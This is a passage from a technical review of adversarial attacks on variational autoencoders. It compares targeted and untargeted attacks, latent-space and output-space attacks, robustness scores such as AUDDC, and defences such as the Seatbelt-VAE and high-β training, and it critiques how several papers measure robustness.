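To count successes automatically, they passed each attacked image through the VAE-GAN, encoded the result again, and gave the new code to the classifier. This extra step raised the classifier's accuracy on attacked images by 60% on average. They reported how often the digit changed at all and how often it changed to the target digit.

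The targeted and untargeted success rates can differ greatly. When the classifier attack aimed at a 4, no starting digit came out as a 4, although most changed into something else at least two thirds of the time. Most of the outputs looked like a 5. Before the extra loop was added, the same attack appeared to succeed nearly every time, because it made the classifier predict a 4 without giving the decoder a code for a convincing 4.

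Whether the output-space or latent-space attack worked better depended on the dataset. On MNIST, they did about equally well. On SVHN, with a zero as the target, the latent-space attack produced convincing zeros in about 85 of 100 reconstructions, compared with about 5 for the output-space attack. The latent-space perturbations were about 19% larger on average, which probably explains only a little of that gap. On CelebA, the output-space attack produced reconstructions that looked more like the target, with slightly smaller perturbations.

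These results look much better for the attacker than those of Tabacof and colleagues, but the perturbations were not faint. An L2 size of 2.96 on a digit is slightly more than that of brightening every pixel by 0.1. In a sample of 12 SVHN attacks aimed at a zero, 11 reconstructions were zeros, but two of the altered inputs already looked like zeros and two more could be read as either a zero or the original digit. In such cases the attacker had added part of the target to the input, so an autoencoder that rebuilds what it is given would show some of the target.

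### Turning the trade-off into a score

Kos and colleagues' success rates need labelled data, and Tabacof and colleagues' curves had to be compared by eye. In 2018 Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a single number that needs neither. For one pair of images, they run the attack at many values of C and plot each result as a point with coordinates

$$u = \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|x - t\|_2}, \qquad v = \frac{\|r_\delta - t\|_2 - \|r_t - t\|_2}{\|r_x - t\|_2 - \|r_t - t\|_2}$$

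where r_x and r_t are the clean reconstructions of the original and the target, and r_δ is the reconstruction under attack. The horizontal coordinate u is the size of the perturbation as a share of the distance between the two images. At u = 1 the attacker could simply replace the original with the target. The vertical coordinate v is 1 when the output is no closer to the target than before the attack, and 0 when it is as close as the model's own reconstruction of the target. The second limit is fair to the attacker, who cannot be expected to get a sharper 3 out of a model than the model can draw.

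Joining the points gives the distortion–distortion curve. The score is the area under this curve, which the paper calls AUDDC and reports multiplied by 100. A reported value near 100 means that the model resisted the attack almost completely.

An autoencoder that copied its input perfectly would score 50, because the best attack gradually blends the original into the target and the output changes at the same rate. A model whose curve falls in a straight line to a hinge halfway along the horizontal axis would score 25, about what plain VAEs scored in the study.

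The score has an advantage over damage because it does not favour a useless model. If a model returns the same grey square for every input, r_x and r_t are identical, so the denominator of v is zero and there is no score. The score's weakness is that it weights faint and gross perturbations equally. A model whose output moves three quarters of the way to the target under a tiny perturbation and then stops also has an area of about 25, like the model with the hinge at halfway, but it is much more dangerous to anyone who checks inputs by eye. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues chose the area over alternatives such as the slope of the curve because it agreed better with their own visual impression of resistance.

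### Seventy-two treatments, and a reversed ranking

They used the score to compare six models: a fully connected VAE, a convolutional VAE, and four versions of DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds its output step by step. They ran DRAW with 1 step and with 16, both with and without an attention mechanism, which restricts each step to a patch of the image. They trained each model on MNIST, SVHN and CelebA with a small and a large latent code, then attacked it both at the output and in the latent code, which made 72 combinations.

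Each treatment used 20 random pairs of images, and every model trained on a given dataset was tested on the same pairs. The attack was run on each pair at 51 values of C, from 0 to about a million, and the results were averaged over 128 runs at each value. In total, there were more than nine million runs. The table gives the scores averaged over datasets and code sizes.

| Model | Latent-space attack | Output-space attack |
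|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 95 | 47 |

DRAW with 16 steps and attention is almost impossible to attack through the latent space, where it scores 95, but it scores only 47 under output-space attacks. Without attention, the 16-step DRAW scores much higher than the convolutional VAE under latent-space attacks (75 to 27) but lower under output-space attacks (26 to 33). The choice of layer can therefore reverse a ranking, and an evaluator who attacks only one layer may recommend the weaker model.

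The paper concludes that both the repeated steps and the attention mechanism make DRAW more resistant. The evidence for attention is good, since attention raised the score at both step counts and under both attacks. The evidence for the steps is much weaker because, without attention, going from 1 step to 16 raised the score from 19 to 75 under latent-space attacks but left it practically unchanged under output-space attacks (27 and 26). The paper also averages the scores for the two kinds of attack, which hides this difference. A real attacker would use whichever attack works better, so the lower score is more relevant, and by that measure the 16-step DRAW without attention is no better than the convolutional VAE.

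The score of 95 is also suspiciously high. An attacker can always blend the original into the target, and at u = 1 this is certain to succeed. A true score of 95 would mean that the model still rebuilds the original from an input that is already nine tenths target. The latent-space search probably failed instead. This may be because DRAW feeds its remaining error back into the encoder at every step, so the attacker has to match a chain of 16 codes, each dependent on the ones before it. The experiment did not test this explanation.

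The results for the two simpler models partly agree with those of Kos and colleagues. On MNIST, the latent-space attack was stronger than the output-space attack against both models (27 versus 35 for the fully connected VAE and 35 versus 56 for the convolutional one, where lower means a stronger attack). On CelebA, the output-space attack was slightly stronger against both. On SVHN, where Kos and colleagues had found a very large gap, the two attacks were almost equally strong.

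In the 2018 averages, the latent-space attack was stronger than the output-space attack against four of the six models, but much weaker against both 16-step versions of DRAW. Across all six models, latent-space attacks left an average score of 46, and output-space attacks left an average of 33. Later papers nevertheless describe the latent-space attack as the strongest known attack on VAEs, and Barrett and colleagues cite Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues, among others, in support.

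Neither attack was stealthy. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues report that no attack rebuilt the target well without immediately visible changes to the input.

### Testing models built to resist

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, used targeted attacks to test a defence, whereas the attacks described so far were on models not designed to withstand them. They argued that a VAE is fragile when its encoder and decoder behave like a lookup table, in which neighbouring codes can stand for unrelated images. Training with more noise in the codes should make neighbouring codes stand for similar images. They used the β-TCVAE to do this, then built a hierarchical version, the Seatbelt-VAE, whose decoder reads every layer of latent variables. An earlier design, whose decoder read only the bottom layer, had gained little from the same training,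 and they suspected that an attacker needed to control only that layer.

They attacked each model in three ways: through the latent code with the KL divergence, through the latent code with the Wasserstein distance, and through the output by making the target image as probable as possible. For each kind of attack, they used 10 pairs of images and 50 penalty values, or 500 attacks per model. Against the Seatbelt-VAE, they attacked all layers at once, which worked better than attacking only the top or bottom layer.

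In one example, the attacker starts from a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman and tries to make the autoencoder output an image of the magazine editor Anna Wintour. The plain VAE's output looks substantially like Wintour. The β-TCVAE's output does not look like her, but it is not a good picture of Jackman either. The Seatbelt-VAE's output still looks like Jackman.

Measurements also showed that, on pictures of chairs and 3D faces, both kinds of regularised model resisted all three attacks better than plain VAEs did, and the Seatbelt-VAE resisted best. As β rose to its largest values, the attackers' final loss on the Seatbelt-VAE grew by a factor of about ten million, and the negative log-likelihood of the target image doubled.

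The factor of ten million is much less informative than it looks. The attacker can always choose zero perturbation, which makes the loss equal to the KL divergence between the clean codes of the two images, so a search that works properly never ends with a higher loss than that. Unless the searches failed, the KL divergence between the clean codes at high β must have been at least ten million times the loss that attackers reached at low β. Much of the increase may therefore come from how the model scales its latent space. The doubling is better evidence because it concerns the target image itself. Willetts and colleagues also measured the L2 distance between outputs and targets, and concluded from it that worse reconstruction at high β did not explain why the attacks failed.

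They also measured how an attack affects a classifier that uses the VAE's latent codes. On SVHN, the attack lowered the classifier's accuracy by 57 percentage points, to 15%, with a plain VAE, and by 21 points, to 57%, with a Seatbelt-VAE. On CIFAR10, the drops were 41 and 9 points. The test used a penalty constant of 1 for every model. A fixed constant tends to produce smaller perturbations against a model with noisier codes, as the earlier example of the two spreads showed, and the Seatbelt-VAE was trained to have noisier codes. Some of its apparent protection could therefore come from a weaker attack.

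### Which target?

The score of a targeted attack also depends on the target. Kos and colleagues ran their latent-space attack on MNIST with two kinds of target for each digit. One was the code of a random image of that digit, and the other was the average code of all its training images. The table gives the share of attacks that produced the target digit, as a range over the nine possible starting digits.

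| Target digit | Code of one random image | Average code of the digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 96–100% |
| 3 | 0–55% | 47–100% |
| 6 | 100% | 53–100% |
| 8 | 0% | 12–100% |

The attack never succeeded when the target was one particular 8. When the target was an average 8, it always succeeded from a 1 and at least sometimes from every other starting digit. For the 6, however, the attack did worse with the average as the target than with a particular 6.

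The attack's 0% success rate with the single 8 is probably due to the classifier labeling the model's reconstruction of that 8 as a 0. Every starting digit except 0 changed class in 100% of cases, though never to an 8, and the 0s never changed class, which is what we would expect in that case. The attack may therefore still have reproduced the chosen image quite faithfully.

An evaluator can reduce this dependence by using many targets and keeping the same pairs for every model. The tests of the Seatbelt-VAE used ten pairs, which is few when a single unlucky image can move a score from one end of the scale to the other. In their 2021 experiments on Fashion MNIST, Kuzina and colleagues attacked 50 images with 10 targets each, drawn evenly from the classes of clothing. They scored each attack by the similarity between its output and the model's reconstruction of the target, a measure that needs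 no classifier.

Some targets also change what the attack tests. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) uses an all-black image as its target and lets the attacker alter the latent code directly, instead of the input, to make the decoder collapse. This attack is formally targeted, but it is closer in purpose to an untargeted attack because an all-black image would not pass for a genuine picture.

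### From a penalty to a budget

The main change in later work is that a hard budget has replaced the penalty. Barrett and colleagues set the two forms of the latent-space attack side by side. In the newer form, the attacker minimises the KL divergence to the target over all perturbations no longer than c:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le c} \; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x+\delta)\,\|\,q(z|t)\big)$$

If δ* is the best perturbation for some penalty constant C, it also solves the budgeted problem with c equal to the length of δ*, because any perturbation that got closer to the target without being longer would have had a lower total. In practice, the two forms differ in how the perturbation's length is set. With a penalty, the length is a result of the search, and against a resistant model it may be close to zero. Willetts and colleagues noticed this with the Seatbelt-VAE, whose attacked inputs hardly differed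 from the originals. If the evaluator sets a budget instead, every model faces perturbations up to the same size.

In 2021, Kuzina and colleagues adopted the budget, measured distance with a symmetric KL divergence that averages the two directions, and also ran targeted attacks on NVAE. In 2022 they put targeted and untargeted attacks into one framework, in which the attacker either minimises the distance to a target or maximises the distance from the clean result under the same budget. Their experiments that year were all untargeted. Targeted attacks had been the usual way to attack a VAE when Camuto and colleagues introduced the maximum-damage attack, but by 2025 Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues compared only attacks that maximise a distance.

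This shift makes it hard to check the older claims of robustness. In their 2022 experiments, Kuzina and colleagues found no consistent advantage for a β-TCVAE with one layer of latent variables over a plain VAE, whereas Willetts and colleagues had found a clear one. The two groups used different datasets and tested for different things. The β-TCVAE's picture that resembled neither Jackman nor Wintour counts as resistance in a targeted test but as damage in an untargeted one.

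## Which weak points does each attack find?

Untargeted and targeted attacks can rank two models in opposite orders even when every search finds its optimum. For example, suppose two autoencoders are exactly linear around an image x, so that f(x + δ) = f(x) + Jδ, where f is the whole autoencoder. Only three input directions, all at right angles to one another, affect the output. Each moves the output in a different direction, and these output directions are also at right angles to one another. Model A stretches the three input directions by factors of 3, 1 and 0.1, while Model B stretches each by 1.5. The attacker has an L2 budget of 0.5.

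An untargeted attack on A uses the whole budget on the first direction and moves the output by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. In B all three directions work equally well, and an attack can move the output by at most 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so B looks twice as robust.

Now suppose the attacker wants a particular output that differs from the clean reconstruction by 0.3 along the third direction. In A this takes a perturbation of length 0.3 / 0.1 = 3.0, which is six times the budget. In B it takes 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. Within the budget, the attacker can move A's output only 0.05 towards the target, which leaves it 0.25 short, so this time A looks more robust.

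The cost of a displacement along one direction is its length divided by the stretch factor. *LatentStealth* (2025), a paper on attacking models that estimate human poses, uses the same formula for the direction of greatest stretch, where the attacker pays least. An untargeted attack always gets to use that cheapest direction. In a targeted attack the target dictates the direction, so the ranking of the two models changes from target to target:

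| Target's displacement from the clean reconstruction | Perturbation needed in A | Perturbation needed in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 along the first direction | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 along the second direction | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 along the third direction | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 along the first direction | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If the target lies at distance 0.3 in a random direction, the attacker can reach it within the budget about 15% of the time in A and always in B. At distance 1.0, the attacker can reach it less than 1% of the time in A and never in B. So an untargeted attack finds the direction the model amplifies most, while a targeted attack tests whether the attacker can produce a particular output.

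For a target that mixes several directions, the smallest sufficient perturbation has length

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{d_i}{s_i}\right)^2}$$

where d_i is the displacement along direction i and s_i the stretch factor. Small stretch factors dominate this sum. A target displaced by 1.0 along the first direction and 0.1 along the third costs 1.05 in A, nearly all of it for the small part along the third direction. In B it costs 0.67. But an attacker who will accept a near miss does better in A, where a perturbation of 0.5 brings the output within 0.06 of this target. The same budget in B leaves it 0.25 away. A targeted test can therefore give different rankings for the same target, depending on whether the evaluator scores the cost of an exact hit or the closeness of the best attempt.

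Whether A's stretch factor of 0.1 is a merit depends on the data. *NAE* (2026) considers small variations around a training image, with covariance Σ, and linearises the autoencoder. The expected squared reconstruction error is then

$$\|x - f(x)\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left[(I - J)\,\Sigma\,(I - J)^{\top}\right]$$

so training pushes J towards the identity, which means a stretch factor of 1, along directions in which the data really vary. It puts no such pressure on other directions. If real images never vary along the third direction, A is right to suppress it, as a good noise remover would. If they do vary that way, A is throwing away detail, and it resists the target for the same reason that it reconstructs badly.

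### Targets the decoder cannot draw

A decoder that receives 20 numbers can produce at most a 20-dimensional surface of images in the 784-dimensional pixel space. Nearly every image an evaluator might pick as a target lies off that surface.

The example can show this with a fourth output direction that no input direction affects in either model. The target now differs from the clean reconstruction by 0.3 along the third direction and 0.4 along the fourth, a total distance of 0.5. The best attack on B closes the whole gap along the third direction but still misses the target by 0.40, which is as close as any input can get. The best attack on A misses by 0.47, which looks like a similar score, although the attack closes hardly any of the gap along the third direction.

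A failed targeted attack may mean either that the model withstood the attack or that no input could have produced the target output. An evaluator can rule out the second explanation by aiming for the model's own reconstruction of the target image, as Kos and colleagues did, because the target image itself produces that output.

Latent-space attacks have a similar problem. The encoder can always produce the code of a real image, but Kos and colleagues also used an average of many codes as a target, and there may be no image that the encoder maps to that average.

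### When success at one attack implies success at the other

The triangle inequality links the two attacks. For any perturbation δ and target t,

$$\|t - f(x)\| \;\le\; \|t - f(x+\delta)\| + \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|$$

The last term is the damage that δ does, and the maximum damage within the budget is at least as large. Rearranging gives

$$\text{maximum damage} \;\ge\; \|t - f(x)\| - \|f(x+\delta) - t\|$$

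or in words, the maximum damage is at least the target's distance from the clean reconstruction minus the distance by which the attack missed. A targeted success on a distant target thus proves that the model can suffer large damage, even if nobody has run an untargeted attack. In B, the hit on the target at 0.3 proves a maximum damage of at least 0.3 (the true value is 0.75). In A, the failed attempt proves only 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05, when the true value is 1.5.

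A successful targeted attack proves more when its target is farther from the original input. If the target differs from a scanned contract by only one digit, even a complete success proves only a small amount of damage.

Large damage, however, does not imply that the attacker can reach a given target. The damage to Model A is 1.5, yet the attacker cannot reach a target only 0.3 away. Large damage proves only that the attacker can reach at least one output far from the clean one, namely the output that the untargeted search found. An untargeted attack can therefore be seen as a targeted attack whose target is chosen after the search. If the attacker chooses the output that was found, the miss distance is zero and the inequality becomes an equality.

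A limit on the damage also limits every targeted attack. B's output cannot move more than 0.75 within the budget, so an attacker will miss any target at distance 1.2 by at least 0.45. An evaluator rarely knows the true limit, because a better search might find more damage.

The inequality holds only if both attacks have the same budget and the evaluator measures all three distances in the same space with the same distance function. For a VAE, the evaluator must also fix the sampling noise or use the mean code. The distance function must obey the triangle inequality, which L2 does and the KL divergence does not. For three normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0, 1 and 2, the KL divergence between neighbours is 0.5, so the two steps add up to 1, but the divergence from the first to the last is 2. An evaluator who runs both attacks with KL objectives should therefore compute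 L2 distances before using the inequality to compare the attacks.

### Finding the most amplified direction

Khan and Storkey showed how to calculate the direction in which small perturbations of a VAE's input are stretched most. They first published the derivation in a 2022 workshop paper, *Adversarial robustness of β-VAE through the lens of local geometry*, and followed it with a longer conference version in 2023.

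The encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and samples a code μ(x) + σ(x)ε. Suppose the clean image and the attacked image share the same noise ε. Since ε has mean 0 and its square has mean 1, the expected squared distance between the two codes is

$$\|\mu(x+\delta) - \mu(x)\|^2 + \|\sigma(x+\delta) - \sigma(x)\|^2$$

which is also the squared Wasserstein distance between the two latent distributions. For a small δ, the change in the mean is about J_μδ and the change in the spread about J_σδ, where J_μ and J_σ are the two Jacobians. The squared distance is then about

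$$\delta^{\top} G\,\delta, \qquad G = J_\mu^{\top} J_\mu + J_\sigma^{\top} J_\sigma$$

Geometers call G a pullback metric because it defines the length of a change in the image as the length of the resulting change in the code.

The attacker wants to maximise δᵀGδ among all perturbations of length c. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$G\,\delta = \lambda\,\delta$$

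which says that δ must be an eigenvector of G, a direction that G rescales without turning. The squared distance is then λc², so the best choice is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Any other perturbation is a mixture of eigenvectors, and its effect is a weighted average of their eigenvalues, which cannot exceed the largest one.

If model A's stretch factors belonged to an encoder, G would have their squares, 9, 1 and 0.01, as eigenvalues. A perturbation of length 0.5 along the top eigenvector gives a squared distance of 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, so the distance is 1.5, as before. In model B, all the eigenvalues are 2.25, so the theorem does not single out any direction.

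Most eigenvalues of a real encoder's metric G are zero because of the bottleneck, although Khan and Storkey describe G as positive definite, which would rule out zeros. Their digit encoder computes its 32 means and 32 spreads from a single layer of 32 units, so at most 32 of G's 784 eigenvalues exceed zero. This does not affect the attack, which needs only the largest eigenvalue.

Kuzina and colleagues had already used a simpler form of the same problem in 2021. They attacked only the mean and approximated its change linearly, so they maximised ‖Jδ‖² with a Jacobian J computed once per image. Under an L2 limit on δ, this problem has only two optimal solutions, the direction that J stretches most and its opposite, unless several directions tie. Some of the variety they saw across starting points may therefore have come from near-ties or searches that stopped early.

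As the earlier calculation showed, gradient ascent turns towards the top direction on its own. In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proved that projected gradient ascent becomes the power method when the network is exactly linear and the steps are very large. The power method repeatedly multiplies a vector by J and Jᵀ until only the top direction is left. In experiments on CIFAR10 image classifiers, they also found that the attack perturbations lined up most closely with the dominant singular directions and less closely with each lower-ranked one. A single gradient step was in general a poor approximation to the top direction, which is why a one-step attack needs the eigenvector itself. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues observe that most attacks on autoencoders also implicitly exploit large singular values,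 and that near-zero ones can hinder the search.

All of this concerns the latent code, and the decoder may shrink the change that moves the code most. Khan and Storkey therefore also derived a version that measures distances between codes by how far the decoder moves the image. It replaces G with

$$J_\mu^{\top} G_z J_\mu + J_\sigma^{\top} G_z J_\sigma$$

where G_z is the decoder's own pullback metric. They found larger top eigenvalues this way and took them as a sign that the latent space is curved. But a decoder that stretched every code change by the same constant factor would also raise the eigenvalues, without any curvature. The distance in the image is still a sum over pixels, and as *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) notes, a pullback metric inherits the limitations of the distance it starts from. It will not notice that one small change erases the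 crossbar of a 7 and another only dims the background.

### One-step attacks and fifty values of β

Khan and Storkey first tested whether one step along the top eigenvector is enough to break a VAE with β = 1. They tried two step sizes, about 0.52 and 0.74, on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CelebA. On all three datasets, the smaller step visibly changed the reconstructions and the larger step made them worse. The evidence consists of example images, but it establishes that the attack works without an iterative search.

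They then tested whether β changes the geometry by training a separate model for each of 50 values of β between 0.01 and 10. They used only MNIST and Fashion MNIST because training 50 models per dataset takes a lot of computation. For each model, they calculated the largest eigenvalue of G, which they call the spectral radius, at the test images. This value fell as β rose. For four of the β values, they also perturbed the test images along each of the five leading eigenvectors, at 40 step sizes. All five directions produced large errors at low β, and comparable errors required larger steps at higher β.

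The result for all five directions matters for targeted attacks because an attacker who can combine several strong directions can steer the output as well as disturb it. Five is still few compared with the 32 directions that might be active.

Some of the protection that high β seems to give in these plots must come from the attack making a smaller change to the image. The paper defines the attacked image as x + δλη, where η is the eigenvector, λ is its eigenvalue and δ here is the step size, so the length of the perturbation grows with the eigenvalue. At a step size of 0.52, and with an eigenvector of length 1, the perturbation would have length 4.7 for model A and 1.2 for model B. The output of A would move eight times as far as that of B, but only twice as far if the perturbations had equal length.

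The fall in the largest eigenvalue depends on the units of the latent code, though not on the step size. Multiplying every code by 10 and having the decoder divide by 10 would leave the reconstructions unchanged but raise the eigenvalues a hundredfold. The KL penalty discourages codes that spread far from the prior, so raising β tends to shrink the code's scale as well as smooth the map. Such rescaling does not affect the decoder-based metric, and Khan and Storkey report that its largest eigenvalue also fell as β rose, which makes their main conclusion considerably more credible. The problem of the grey square remains, since a model whose code ignored the image would have a largest eigenvalue of zero.

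Because high β degrades reconstructions, they also tried another remedy. They mixed pairs of training images and penalised the VAE if the mixed image's code differed from the same mixture of the two images' codes, or if the decoder didn't turn the mixed code back into the mixed image. This also lowered the largest eigenvalue on both datasets. They give example pictures to show that reconstructions stayed good.

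### An entropy score that points the wrong way

Khan and Storkey wanted a second score, for how unevenly the encoder stretches different directions. They chose the von Neumann entropy, which comes from quantum physics, and wrote it as

$$S = -\sum_k \lambda_k \log \lambda_k$$

They take a high S to mean that the stretching is uneven, so they expect a robust model to have a low S. In their experiments, S fell as β rose, and they concluded that a high β makes the stretching more even.

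For eigenvalues that add up to 1, as the definition in physics requires, the reading should be the reverse. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) states that, with D directions, the entropy reaches its maximum, log D, only when all the eigenvalues are equal, and is zero only when a single direction has all the weight. Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank* converts this entropy into a count of directions, which need not be a whole number, by dividing the values by their sum, computing the entropy and taking its exponential. In an example from *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026), eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2 have an effective rank of 1.38, while the more even pair 1.2 and 0.8 has 1.96.

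By the same calculation, model A has an entropy of 0.33 and an effective rank of 1.4, and model B has an entropy of 1.10 and an effective rank of 3. A would count as the more even of the two under Khan and Storkey's rule.

A second difficulty is that their formula, as printed, does not divide the eigenvalues by their sum, so S depends on both their size and their evenness. Two eigenvalues of 0.1 give S = 0.46 and two of 0.01 give S = 0.09, although both pairs are perfectly even. If the eigenvalues were not normalised, the fall in S might only reflect the earlier finding that high β shrinks them. If they were normalised, the fall would mean that high β concentrates the stretching in fewer directions, which is plausible because a strong KL penalty can switch off latent numbers. The fall in S does not show that high β removes the preferred direction in either case.

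If correctly normalised, the entropy would still be useful alongside the largest eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue limits what an untargeted attack can do, and the effective rank roughly indicates how many directions a targeted attacker can steer in. The entropy takes more computation, though, because it requires all the eigenvalues. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025), which analyses VAE decoders, calls the full set of singular values intractable for high-dimensional latent spaces and estimates only the largest ones.

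### Where the theorem stops

The eigenvector is the best perturbation only while the linear approximation holds. Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026), in *Beyond Local Linearity*, tested how far it holds for image encoders. They moved each image in 2,048 random directions, at 17 sizes of perturbation, and divided the average squared movement of the features by the value that the pullback metric predicts. In every trained encoder, the ratio started near 1, rose to a peak above it, and later declined, so the local metric underestimates how far the features move over a middle range of perturbation sizes. Encoders trained to resist attacks reached their peak at perturbations 10 to 30 times larger than the others did.

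These were encoders for classifying images, and an average over random directions is weak evidence about the worst one. Roth and colleagues followed the worst directions, also in classifiers, and found that the largest singular value of a normally trained network grew as they moved away from the image. If VAEs behave similarly, a calculation at the clean image will tend to understate the effect a larger perturbation can have.

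The theorem also assumes an L2 budget, but many of the evaluations described earlier used an L-infinity budget. Suppose that the three input directions of model A are three separate pixels, each of which may change by up to 0.5. The attacker will then change all three at once, causing damage of 1.58, and the best perturbation is a corner of a cube, not an eigenvector. Roth and colleagues note that finding the best corner is NP-hard for large models even when the network is exactly linear, so no known efficient method always finds it.

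Measuring the budget by what people notice would again change which weak point the attack finds. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a paper on attacks that paraphrase text, measures the budget with a second metric B and shows that the best direction is the leading solution of Gδ = λBδ. If viewers were four times as sensitive to changes along A's first direction as to the others, the attacker would do better with the second direction, where the stretch factor is only 1 but the change is much harder to see.

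The best direction also changes if the evaluator measures distance from the original image, because the attack then starts by increasing the existing reconstruction error. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) shows that this first step follows the top singular direction only if the existing error, weighted by the stretch factors, lies mainly along that direction. For instance, if A's clean reconstruction had an error of 5 along the second direction, the best attack would use the whole budget there and raise the error to 5.5, compared with 5.2 for an attack along the top direction.

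Finally, Khan and Storkey studied only untargeted attacks. For a linear model, the targeted counterpart has a simple solution as well. The best perturbation has the component

$$\delta_i = \frac{s_i\, d_i}{s_i^2 + \nu}$$

along each direction i, where ν is zero if the target is within reach and otherwise just large enough to keep δ within the budget. The stretch factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the attacker spends little on a strongly amplified direction, because a little is enough there. If the target differs from A's clean reconstruction by 0.3 along all three directions, the best perturbation of length 0.5 moves the output by 0.30, 0.28 and 0.04. About 64% of its squared length goes into the third direction, where it achieves almost nothing.

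## What happens when both attacks are run on the same model?

In theory, the two attacks can rank a pair of models in opposite orders, but researchers have seldom run both on a real autoencoder to check. Most studies use one kind. Willetts and colleagues used targeted attacks, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues used untargeted ones on CelebA faces, and Barrett and colleagues are among the few who used both. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual distinction, in which untargeted attacks test general fragility and targeted attacks test whether someone can steer the representation.

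The 2021 study by Kuzina and colleagues comes closest to a clean comparison, which would use the same model, images and budget for both attacks and measure both at the output.

### Both attacks on Fashion MNIST

Kuzina and colleagues trained VAEs with 128 latent dimensions on Fashion MNIST, at several values of β up to 10. They attacked 50 test images, using 10 targets per image to make 500 targeted adversarial inputs and six starting points per image to make 300 untargeted ones. Both attacks limited the perturbation to a length of 1, which is about 0.036 per pixel if spread evenly over a 784-pixel image.

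They measured damage by MS-SSIM and also measured how far each attack moved the latent distribution. For this latent displacement, Ω, they averaged the KL divergence in both directions:

$$\Omega = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x+\delta)\,\|\,q(z|x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,q(z|x+\delta)\big)$$

and then averaged the result over all the attacks.

A high β did not protect these models from either attack. At high β, the targeted attacks still produced outputs closer to the target's reconstruction than to the clean one, and the perturbed inputs looked as much like the originals as they did at lower β. The untargeted attacks also still changed the reconstructions. Latent displacement fell as β rose, so measuring it alone would have suggested a more robust encoder.

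It is harder to say which attack did more damage, because the results are plotted without a table of values and the attacks were not run on equal terms. The targeted attack used the real network and matched both the mean and the spread of the target's code. The untargeted attack used only the linear approximation of the mean, and its scores are averages over the six starts. Since the untargeted attack was probably weaker than it could have been, its success is good evidence that the model is fragile, though the damage it caused is a poor estimate of the maximum possible.

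### Why latent displacement can fall while attacks succeed

A targeted attack that succeeds completely gives the attacked image the same latent distribution as the target. Its latent displacement then equals the divergence between the latent distributions of the original and the target. This depends on how far apart the model places the two images, not on how difficult the attack was.

Raising β brings all the latent distributions closer to the prior, and so closer to each other. Suppose a model has a single latent number. At low β it gives a shirt a mean of 1 and a shoe a mean of −1, both with spread 0.1. At high β the means are 0.5 and −0.5, and both spreads are 0.8. An attacker turns the shirt into the shoe in each model:

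| | Distance between means | Spread | Latent displacement of a perfect attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low β | 2 | 0.1 | 200 |
| High β | 1 | 0.8 | 0.78 |

Dividing by the squared spread makes the measured displacement 256 times smaller at high β, even though the attacker reached exactly the target code in both cases. An untargeted attack has no target code to fix its displacement, but the same division shrinks its score too.

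### Eight levels of NVAE

For NVAE, the deep hierarchical model, the 2021 study reports only targeted attacks. Kuzina and colleagues took a model that others had already trained on CelebA, and paired 15 original faces with 3 targets each, which gave 45 adversarial inputs per setting. They varied how many of the top levels of latent variables the attack tried to match:

| | 1 level attacked | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels |
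|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent displacement | 270 | 281 | 328 | 803 |
| Similarity of clean and attacked reconstructions | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Similarity of target and attacked reconstructions | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Similarity of original and attacked inputs | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Going from one level to eight nearly tripled the latent displacement, from 270 to 803. But the similarity between clean and attacked reconstructions also rose, from 0.25 to 0.46, so ranking these attacks by displacement would put the least damaging one first.

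Part of the increase probably comes from how the displacement is calculated. The paper defines the latent distribution for these attacks as the product over the attacked levels, and the KL divergence of such a product is a sum with one term per level. Adding levels can only add to the sum. The displacement per attacked level falls from 270 to about 100.

The rest of the explanation involves the lower levels. The top of the hierarchy sets the broad features of a face, and the researchers assume the lower levels supply detail and are less useful to an attacker. An attack on eight levels has to match all of them with one small perturbation. If the lower levels have small spreads, their mismatches dominate the divergence, so the search uses much of its budget on details that barely show. This would explain why the attack gets worse at copying the face, although nobody tested it directly. When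 Willetts and colleagues attacked the Seatbelt-VAE, matching all layers worked best, but that model's decoder takes input from every layer.

The paper concludes that the attacked reconstructions are closer to the targets than to the originals. The table supports this for one, two and four levels, but at eight levels the output is slightly closer to the clean reconstruction (0.46 against 0.42). The table also doesn't show how similar the reconstructions of two different faces are before any attack, so it is unclear how much of the similarity to the target comes from the attack. The example pictures are more convincing because the attacked reconstructions copy the target's head position, hairstyle and smile.

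Kuzina and colleagues also checked whether the model could be used to detect the attack. They used a score from anomaly detection, which estimates how improbable an input is when the encoder supplies only the upper levels and the prior fills in the rest. Whichever levels they included, the attacked inputs scored as more anomalous than the real images, both originals and targets. A perturbation that is nearly invisible to a person can therefore still raise the model's anomaly score.

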